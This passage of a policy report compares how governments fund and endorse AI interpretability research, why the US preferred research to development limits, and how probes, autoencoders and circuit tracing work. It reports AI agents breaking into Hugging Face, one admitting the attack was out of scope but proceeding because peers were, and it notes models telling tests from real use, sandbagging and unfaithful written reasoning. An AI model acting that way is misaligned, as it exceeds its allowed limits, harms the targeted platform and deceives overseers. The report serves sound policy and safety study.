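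Even that topic differs from most mechanistic interpretability. A theory of training might predict that a certain kind of network will memorise its data, but it would not identify the part of a particular model that inserts security holes. It could still help researchers decide where to look by showing what structures training tends to produce.

The foundation states how many projects it expects to fund and roughly what each will get, so the size of each year's call is simple to estimate. The figures cover direct costs only, over three or four years:

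- In 2025 it planned about 15 exploratory projects at 400,000 yuan, 6 larger ones at 3 million, and 3 of the largest at 8–12 million. The total is 48–60 million yuan, or about $7–8 million at CSET's exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar.
- In 2026 it planned about 5 projects at 2 million yuan and 4 at 3–5 million. The total is 22–30 million yuan, or about $3–4 million at the same rate.
- The 2026 topic on why neural networks behave as they do would get 3–5 million yuan, or about $400,000–700,000, if the foundation funds one project on it.

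The 2026 call is about half the size of the previous one and omits the small exploratory projects that might have suited a young researcher with an unusual idea about model internals. Earlier projects are still running and other Chinese agencies also fund AI research, so a single year's call is not evidence that China is losing interest. But a comparison with American spending that relies on the programme's title will greatly overstate how much China spends on interpretability.

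In September 2024, a Chinese national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework that lists poor explainability among the risks that come from models themselves. The committee was concerned that opaque reasoning makes it hard to predict outputs, correct faults, and establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. It recommended that developers keep improving explainability. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the committee issued a revision on 15 September 2025, which classifies risks more finely and includes a way to grade them but keeps the overall structure.

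The framework matters because it gives explainability a place in China's safety policy as well as its science policy, though it does not pay for research. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that Chinese plans for AI standards show growing concern about people losing control of AI systems. If the research foundation comes to share that concern, it would have a reason to fund more work on the internals of large models, but its 2026 topics show little sign of this yet.

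### Canada and two international texts

Canada's contribution is small, and little of it is clearly for interpretability. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, also the American centre's initials before its latest renaming) supports research through CIFAR, a research organisation with government funding. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects within Britain's Alignment Project. Each gets $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, so the first year's grants total $660,000.

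The directors of the Canadian programme said that the projects would help make AI systems "safe, trustworthy and interpretable". None of the four projects has interpretability in its title. The closest to interpretability research is by Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, who would generate artificial data from simulated particle physics. He would know exactly which hidden quantities had produced the data, so he could test whether a model had learned those quantities or only a pattern that resembles them. Researchers who study language models can rarely do this, because nobody knows the full set of rules behind human writing.

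Another of the Canadian projects addresses a problem that people often give as a reason for interpretability research, but takes a different approach. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, would estimate the chance of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in ten million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 will almost certainly see nothing. An interpretability researcher would look inside the model for the cause of the failure, while Jiang would adapt statistical methods for rare events. If her approach works, a government could judge how often a model fails without understanding why, although engineers might still need to know the cause to fix the model.

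Singapore's best-known contribution is hosting the April 2025 conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, took part. The consensus divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Interpretability could help with all three. For example, a reliable probe for deception could help testers detect that a model was hiding something, help developers correct it, and help monitor the model in use. The consensus provides no funding for its priorities, and researchers' participation does not commit their governments to spend anything.

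The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, reviews the evidence with backing from about thirty countries. The independent experts who wrote it do not recommend particular policies. In the previous edition, in January 2025, they wrote that developers still understood little about how their models work inside, which made it harder to predict problems and to fix known ones. In the 2026 edition they added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This strengthens UK AISI's case for examining internals.

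### Endorsement with and without regulation

Governments that regulate AI have endorsed this research about as readily as those that don't. The EU has the broadest AI law. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, and it had a grant programme with "explainable" in its title three years before the White House made its recommendation. Britain and Canada have no general AI law. Britain has given the most specific endorsement of mechanistic work, while Canada's endorsement is little more than a remark from the directors of its programme.

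Regulation may influence what kind of explanation a government wants. In the AI Act, European legislators asked for explanations that a bank can use or a customer can understand, while TC260 wanted to trace faults and assign responsibility. UK AISI cannot order a company to explain anything, so it needs methods that show whether its own tests are reliable, which has led it to study model internals. But this pattern is based on a handful of cases, and China's research programme doesn't fit it well. Britain's choice may also have more to do with the specialists the institute hired than with the absence of a law.

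The funding amounts are harder to compare because the Chinese totals are for single annual calls and the Canadian grants are part of the British-led project. Adding those grants to the project's total could count them twice.

| Government | Wording | Stated reason | Instrument and degree of endorsement | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Interpretability", including mechanistic work | To detect deception and sandbagging, protect the public and remove a barrier to adoption | In-house teams and the Alignment Project; spending | £27 million for 60 alignment projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI; no separate total for interpretability |
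| European Union | "Transparency" and "clear and meaningful explanations" | To let users interpret outputs and tell people about decisions that affect them | AI Act; a legal duty, outside the degrees of research support | No research money under these duties; Horizon Europe is separate |
| China, research foundation | "Explainable" (or "interpretable") and generalisable AI | To correct weaknesses in deep learning, advance science and lead international competition | Annual calls for grants; a programme with planned spending | 48–60 million yuan in the 2025 call and 22–30 million in the 2026 call, mostly for other subjects |
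| China, TC260 | Poor explainability as a risk | To predict outputs, correct faults and assign responsibility | AI Safety Governance Framework; naming the problem | None |
| Canada | "Safe, trustworthy and interpretable" | To make AI safe and beneficial for the public | Grants within the Alignment Project; spending on safety, with interpretability as a stated aim | $1 million commitment; four grants of $165,000 for the first year |
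| Singapore, as host | Research priorities for assessment, development and control | To agree on safety research across countries | Singapore Consensus; a list of priorities from researchers | None attached |
| United States, for comparison | "Interpretability", with control and robustness | To use AI in high-stakes national security work | AI Action Plan and AI Forge; a programme | Up to $1.5 million per project; no published total |

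## Why was interpretability easier to endorse than limits on AI development?

The White House's AI Action Plan backed interpretability alongside control, adversarial robustness and evaluations. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) points to similar measures, including regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under real conditions, and a centre for sharing information about cyber threats. Bullock listed federal tests for national security risks first among the parts of the plan he liked.

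All these measures would give the government more information about AI systems, but no power to stop them. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) quotes ARI president Brad Carson, who saw the plan as combining more oversight with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". Why did the US government prefer research and testing to limits on American developers? Some other governments did adopt limits. The EU can order the recall of a model, and China requires security assessments for many public chatbots.

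### Binding rules in the states

American states have also passed binding rules, though these mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model, the state can enforce that promise, but the company decides what to promise.

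New York came closer to a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the amended law relies on disclosure, much as California's does. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to this approach. An auditor can report that a developer is ignoring its own safety plan, but the report does not by itself block a release. Under the definitions used here, all three are binding rules but not development limits.

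The White House has opposed even disclosure rules when a state proposed them. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Republican wrote the bill, and a Utah House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

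The letter may reflect a dislike of state laws more than of disclosure. President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress had been less willing to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

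State rules have also become weaker without a federal ban on them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the change and EPIC's complaint that the new law, which relies on giving people notice, drops many safety and testing requirements. Even legislators who were willing to regulate AI companies tended to end up with disclosure rules.

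### From 90 days to 30

The federal government's policy on testing models before release shows more clearly what it would accept. In May 2026 officials drafted an executive order asking developers to give the government their most capable models 90 days before public release. *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* (Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw, 2026) describes a split among the president's supporters. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer wanted the government to approve potentially dangerous systems before companies could deploy them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's lead AI official in March, resisted mandatory requirements. The populists' case had grown stronger because developers warned that their new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could make cyberattacks much worse.

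The White House postponed the signing on 21 May, and Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the text rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. Even so, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as the administration's biggest step towards federal oversight of AI.

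Companies cared about the number of days because a longer delay would postpone more sales. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a 90-day delay would postpone about $2.5 billion in sales, a 30-day delay about $820 million, and a 14-day delay about $380 million. The company might recover much of this later, or finish its own tests while the government did its work. But even the 14-day delay would postpone sales worth about 25 times the cost of ten taxpayer-funded AI Forge projects at the $1.5 million cap.

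| Policy | Who pays | Can it delay a release? | US federal treatment up to 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Taxpayers, with some help from companies | No | Recommended in the AI Action Plan; AI Forge set up to fund it |
| Evaluations | Taxpayers for government tests, companies for their own | Not unless someone must act on the results | Recommended in the plan; voluntary agreements with developers |
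| Pre-release testing | Government testers, and companies through staff time and any delay | Yes, if the developer takes part | Voluntary, with up to 30 days of access |
| Licensing | Companies, and taxpayers for the regulator | Yes, until the regulator approves | June order rules out using it to create a licence |
| Compute caps | Mainly the largest developers | Yes, and they can prevent training altogether | No cap on American developers; export controls on chips for some foreign ones |
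| Pause | Developers, investors and customers who must wait | Yes | None imposed; voluntary commitments instead |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has set out criteria that help to explain the pattern. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were responding to AI company employees who wanted governments to "pace" frontier development. They were unsure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that a government would be unlikely to regret. Such a measure should:

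- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

An interpretability grant is easy to endorse, largely because it doesn't restrict anyone. A general licensing system is harder to endorse, since established companies might use the regulator to keep out competitors. A pause on training wouldn't necessarily slow the use of existing models, but it would be an expensive mistake if the danger turned out to be small.

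Yet Fist and colleagues also want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage certain risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. So a policy can be low-regret and still put duties on companies. The White House could have asked for such duties alongside the research in its plan, so caution about uncertain risks doesn't fully explain why it left them out.

### More use of AI, including by the military

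Officials justified interpretability research as a way to increase the use of AI, and they supported other measures that make AI easier to adopt. This is what we would expect if they backed the research for that reason. The Action Plan argues that the research would lead to greater use of AI in national security. DARPA describes AI Forge as a test of the hypothesis that this kind of research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". The British government also gave adoption as one of its reasons. The other measures include the sandboxes, which are meant to help companies try out new systems.

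But the US military did not wait for the research. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, its generative AI hub, in December 2025, a month before AI Forge's first workshop. In July 2026 it gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on a data platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. That is more than 500 times the cap on a single AI Forge project. A chatbot for office work is much less risky than an autonomous weapon, so the department could sensibly buy one first. But if its leaders had thought poor understanding was the main obstacle to using AI, they would have had good reason to spend more on interpretability.

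The hope of wider use of AI also does not explain every earlier endorsement. The Obama administration was partly interested in fairness, and in its 2023 programme NSF asked for evidence that a system was safe, whether or not that evidence would lead anyone to use it.

### No duty on companies

A government that mainly wanted to avoid burdening companies would support voluntary measures and resist even inexpensive requirements. The Utah letter fits this explanation well, because publishing a safety plan costs a large developer very little. The June order fits it even better, because the objection to state laws did not apply to a federal order. The White House kept the testing, shortened the wait and left companies free to refuse.

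The administration sometimes puts conditions on AI companies, such as the plan's ideological test for language models that agencies buy. A company can avoid that test by not selling to the government, whereas a licence would apply whoever its customers were. Still, the test shows that officials will burden companies for a purpose they care about enough.

More basically, the wish to spare companies new duties explains why officials found limits unattractive, but not why they endorsed interpretability in particular. Plenty of research puts no duty on companies, and most of it never appears in a national strategy. An official who wanted to avoid regulation could, for example, have funded better batteries for data centres instead.

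### Agencies that already give grants

Interpretability may have been easier to endorse partly because research was easy to arrange. DARPA and NSF already had budgets, programme managers and years of experience with explainable AI, so the White House could give them another task without going to Congress. A licensing system would need a new law, a regulator and people qualified to judge applications. After the White House brought AI executives together in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

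Research started more slowly than this explanation would lead us to expect, and new kinds of oversight started more quickly. DARPA had to create a new forum for AI Forge, and the first call took ten months. A small group that included the White House chief of staff and Kratsios drafted the order on testing in about a month, according to Freifeld and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair because an order is only a document and the testing also had to be organised. But it suggests that officials could move fast on oversight when they wanted to.

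The government also had some of the institutions it would have needed to limit AI development. The Commerce Department already decides which advanced chips companies may export, and its AI centre tests models, though neither could have licensed American models without new legal powers. Existing grant programmes do help to explain why support for interpretability research continued under different presidents, since each new administration found agencies already supporting it.

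### Words without a party label

Interpretability's name may also have made it easier to endorse. If labels matter, an administration would be likely to drop words it associates with its opponents and keep work it can describe in neutral terms.

There is good evidence that the British and US governments cared about wording. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The following month Wired reported that NIST had sent the US institute's outside partners new instructions that dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and made reducing ideological bias a priority. In June the US government also removed "safety" from its institute's name. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*,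 Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security for too long.

Much of the institute's work continued under the new name. The centre would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for ARI, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Fairness fared worse because the White House objected to the subject as well as the word. It asked for diversity, equity and inclusion to be cut from NIST's risk framework, but not explainability.

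In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in their official communications. During a nationwide halt to air traffic that November, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). NIST renamed its centre again, to CAISSI, but the centre has nearly the same duties and its agreements with companies are still voluntary.

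These changes suggest that vocabulary was not a major cause. The administration disliked the name used for testing, so officials changed the name and kept the testing. They could have done the same if interpretability had been called "safety transparency". Licensing was described in familiar terms with no link to either party, as similar to the approval of medicines, but the White House still ruled it out.

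A neutral name probably made support easier to announce. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* places many of the plan's provisions within a growing bipartisan consensus. But the split over the May draft shows that support for stricter rules was no longer limited to one party either. Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021, told Reuters that calling for new regulation went against her political views but that AI required a different approach.

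### What the companies wanted

AI companies and their trade groups were delighted with the Action Plan, which Axios called the industry's dream. If their support explains the interpretability passage, we would expect them to have asked for the research, or at least praised it specifically.

Blockchain.News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster U.S. Leadership* reports that Anthropic praised the plan's focus on interpretability, control and robustness as important for managing the risks of powerful AI. In the statements that Iyer collected, the trade groups NetChoice and TechNet didn't mention interpretability. NetChoice welcomed cuts to red tape, and TechNet thanked the administration for workforce training, infrastructure and fewer regulatory barriers. Carson, whose group ARI campaigns for AI safeguards, was the only person in the collection who mentioned interpretability. MacKenzie's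 *White House Releases AI Action Plan* reports that ARI says it had proposed interpretability research to the administration, though many others had proposed it too.

Corporate praise was also not enough to get a policy adopted. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, which Axios quoted, that strict export controls and transparency standards were still "crucial next steps", but the administration later approved chip sales to China and opposed Utah's transparency bill.

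Corporate opposition seems to have had more effect. The Washington Times (2026) reports that others said the resistance to the draft testing order came from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. The White House then cut the testing period by two-thirds. Nobody in the industry had a comparable reason to fight a university grant for interpretability research, which needed companies not to oppose it more than it needed their support.

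### Work the market may neglect

Economists commonly argue that governments should fund research that would benefit many companies but that no single company would pay for. Suppose a $10 million study of model internals would save each of eight AI companies $3 million. Together they would save $24 million, but none would pay for the study alone, and each might hope that a rival would. A government can pay for it and give everyone the results.

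DARPA has made a version of this argument for AI Forge, calling the research "pre-competitive", meaning work that companies can share before they compete over products. If this had been the White House's reason, the Action Plan should have identified what companies were neglecting and set aside enough money to fill the gap, but it does neither. DARPA settled on the neglected problems after the 2026 workshop, so the argument looks more like a way of choosing projects than the original reason for the programme.

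Companies also fund some of this work, and OpenAI's gift to Britain's Alignment Project pays for research that its rivals can use. The market may still provide too little, but that argument for public funding applies equally to control, robustness and better evaluations. It is also irrelevant to limits, because a government could fund neglected research and license models at the same time.

### The race with China

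The last explanation is that officials believed limits would help China. If so, they should have rejected measures that slow American companies and refused to strengthen Chinese companies. The evidence fits the first prediction. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the May order over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, whereas an interpretability grant doesn't slow any American company.

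The second part fits badly with the administration's decisions on chip exports. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. But the approvals show that officials were willing to give up some of the American advantage in computing power when a large American company wanted the sales.

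Interpretability research may help China too, since a laboratory in Beijing could download AI Forge's open-source tools as easily as one in Boston. It is reasonable to accept this so that other scientists can check the results, but releasing the tools openly is an odd choice if the main aim was to stay ahead of China. China also has its own rules for chatbots, which shows that a government can compete in AI and still regulate it.

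### After the break-ins

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The break-in tested all these explanations, because it gave the White House a strong reason to accept limits if it was ever going to. Trump had signed the June order a month earlier, so that order was not a response to the break-in.

Officials continued with voluntary reviews. They briefed a few companies on how the reviews under the June order would work but refused to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Hours after the briefing, OpenAI reported two more security breaches. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had praised the Action Plan a year earlier, now complained of a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, because a company may not feel free to refuse a review when it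 doesn't know what would happen if it did. But the framework still falls short of a licensing regime because it gives the government no legal power to block a release.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that there is no formal way to enforce these commitments.

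Interpretability research is not one of the four commitments. A company might use it to monitor a model, but could also rely on logs and ordinary tests. When officials had to respond to a real failure, they turned to controls and audits, which companies can start using immediately. Research that may take years was easy to endorse in a long-term plan but offered little help in an emergency.

Some of the response had legal force. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also joined a new White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. These steps can lead to penalties for past conduct, and fear of penalties may make companies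 more careful, but they don't require approval before a release. Ferguson has warned that companies might use safety to argue for rules that keep out competitors.

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. NIST has announced practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing.

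The White House also took closer control of the government's testers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. *AP sources* (2026), carried by PBS News in November, said that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Being closer to decision-makers could make the testers' work more influential, but it could also make it harder for them to deliver bad news about a model that the White House wants to promote.

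Congress may still change course. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models that she had introduced with a Republican. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. These rules would be binding but would not limit AI development. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, goes further and wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. As of 1 December 2026, Congress had not passed either proposal.

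### How well the explanations survive

The best-supported explanation is that officials wanted to avoid imposing duties and delays on AI developers. It correctly predicts the cut from 90 days to 30, the rejection of licensing, and the voluntary Accord after the break-ins. It doesn't explain why the White House chose interpretability research over other harmless projects. The best answer to that is the promise of wider use of AI, which officials gave as their reason in the plan and again in AI Forge. Their statements are not conclusive, though, because the Pentagon was spending heavily on AI in the meantime.

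Existing grant programmes come third. They made the research cheap to continue and meant the White House already had agencies to name, but they can't explain why it refused limits when it could organise new oversight quickly. Corporate attitudes come fourth. They mattered mainly because companies' opposition to delays reinforced the government's own reluctance to impose limits. The companies' praise for interpretability came after the plan and probably had little influence on its contents.

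The evidence for competition with China as an explanation comes more from what officials said than from what they did. Competition probably helped delay the May order, but the chip approvals show that commercial interests could outweigh it. Vocabulary is a weaker explanation because both governments changed names they disliked but kept most of the testing. It may explain why the White House wrote "interpretability" instead of "safety", but that matters less than why it backed the research.

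Market neglect is the weakest explanation. It is a good argument for publicly funding interpretability, perhaps the best one, but there is little sign that it influenced the White House in 2025.

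## Can interpretability research deliver what the policy documents ask of it?

Public money for interpretability is well spent only if the research can do what officials want from it. The White House's argument in the AI Action Plan, and DARPA's call for ways to "predict, explain, and audit" models, amount to three demands that researchers can test:

- Explain a given output. Researchers should be able to name the internal steps that produced it, and changing one of those steps should change the output as they expect.
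- Predict behaviour in new conditions. What researchers learn from a model's internals should tell them how it will act on inputs unlike those they studied.
- Support a decision to deploy. The evidence should change an official's estimate of the danger, including when researchers look for a problem and find nothing.

### Probes, features and interventions

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. These numbers are called activations, and most work on model internals consists of reading or changing them.

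The simplest way to read a model's activations is with a linear probe, like the one in the earlier example of catching sandbagging. To detect harmful requests, a researcher would train the probe on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Training fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b, where x is the activations at one layer, is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. A probe takes very little compute to train and run, but it can only find something the researcher has thought of and can label. It also can't show that the model uses the information, only that the activations contain it.

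A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a separate network that many researchers use to break activations into the simpler features described earlier. One half, the encoder, turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. The other half, the decoder, uses f to rebuild an approximation of the activations, x̂. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

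loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which counts the active features and multiplies the count by a price, λ. Suppose λ is 0.1. An encoding with 3 active features and an error of 0.4 has a loss of 0.7, while one with 10 active features and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 1.1, so training favours the first even though it is less accurate. (Some versions penalise the total strength of the features instead of counting them.)

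Researchers hope that with so few features active, each will represent one concept, but neither term in the loss measures whether a person can understand a feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that some features were active on a large share of tokens and often had no clear meaning. The penalty limits only the average number of active features, so a few can be active very often if the rest are rarely active.

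To find out what causes an output, a researcher has to change the activations, as in the earlier example of replacing activity from a 2024 prompt with activity from a 2023 one. She can also switch off a single feature, strengthen it or swap it for another. If the output doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant, or another pathway may be producing the same result.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic combined features and interventions to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was then selling. When they gave it "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

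The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace some of the original model's neurons. Few of these features are active at once, as in an autoencoder. The researchers kept the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and added correction terms wherever the replacement's activity differed from the original's. They then calculated how strongly each active feature had influenced the others and the answer, dropped the ones that contributed little, and grouped the rest by hand.

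In the resulting graph of the proposed mechanism, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, it wrote something that wasn't a capital. In the strongest test, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for "California". When they substituted these for the "Texas" features in the original prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

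This is strong evidence for the two-step route. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing a feature for Texas should not have produced the capital of California. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to match the results.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and they warn that even the successful explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, plus time for the interventions that test the explanation. If an agency asked about 100 puzzling outputs and each took that long, it would pay for 100 to 200 hours of expert work and get about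 25 explanations, which would still need to be tested.

Outside researchers can now draw such graphs themselves for models whose weights are public, using software Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Anthropic cautions that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### Words the model hasn't written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper way to find unspoken steps, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

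J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, t′ is that token or any later one, and E is the average. To read a new prompt, the researchers multiply its activations by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones these activations would tend to make the model write, now or later, in an average context.

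One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues then tried such swaps on 50 factual prompts with a known unspoken step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fit the new step on 54% of the prompts, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so on 70%. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, because the direction for "ant" might contain a little of the answer "6", in which case the first swap would not be evidence of reasoning. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has computed the answer.

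These figures are better evidence than hand-picked successes, but they don't show an improvement from a quarter to 70%. The researchers chose prompts whose hidden step they already knew, whereas an official puzzled by an output would need them to discover that step.

Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, a competitor. He replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. On some of the prompts he checked, though, swapping the unspoken step worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the sceptic's objection may still hold for those prompts.

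An obvious alternative is to ask the model why it gave an answer, or to read the reasoning it writes before answering. This worked fairly well after the Hugging Face break-in. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which admitted that the attack was out of scope but then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it". The agent probably wasn't hiding its motive, since it wrote down its own misconduct.

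Written reasoning isn't always so accurate. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude starting from a target answer and making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. They also found that Claude adds two numbers with one circuit for the last digit and another for the rough size of the total. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that a model's explanation of how it adds has little to do with how it does so. An investigator who relied on the model's own account would get these cases wrong and could discover the error only by studying the model's internals.

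Researchers can therefore sometimes meet the demand to explain an output. For certain short prompts, they can identify a step in the model's computation, change it, and get the result they expected. They can't yet do this for whichever output an official asks about, and an agent's decisions over forty days are much more complex than a single answer about state capitals. The lens also depends on a vocabulary of words, so it can't be applied directly to a credit model that outputs only a risk score.

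### Harmful requests in new disguises

The best evidence on prediction comes from a 2025 experiment that its designers, Smith and colleagues, regard mainly as a failure. They tested whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't, by trying to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt even when the user adds a jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's safety training.

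They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples of activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, covering four kinds of jailbreak. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other data sets, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.

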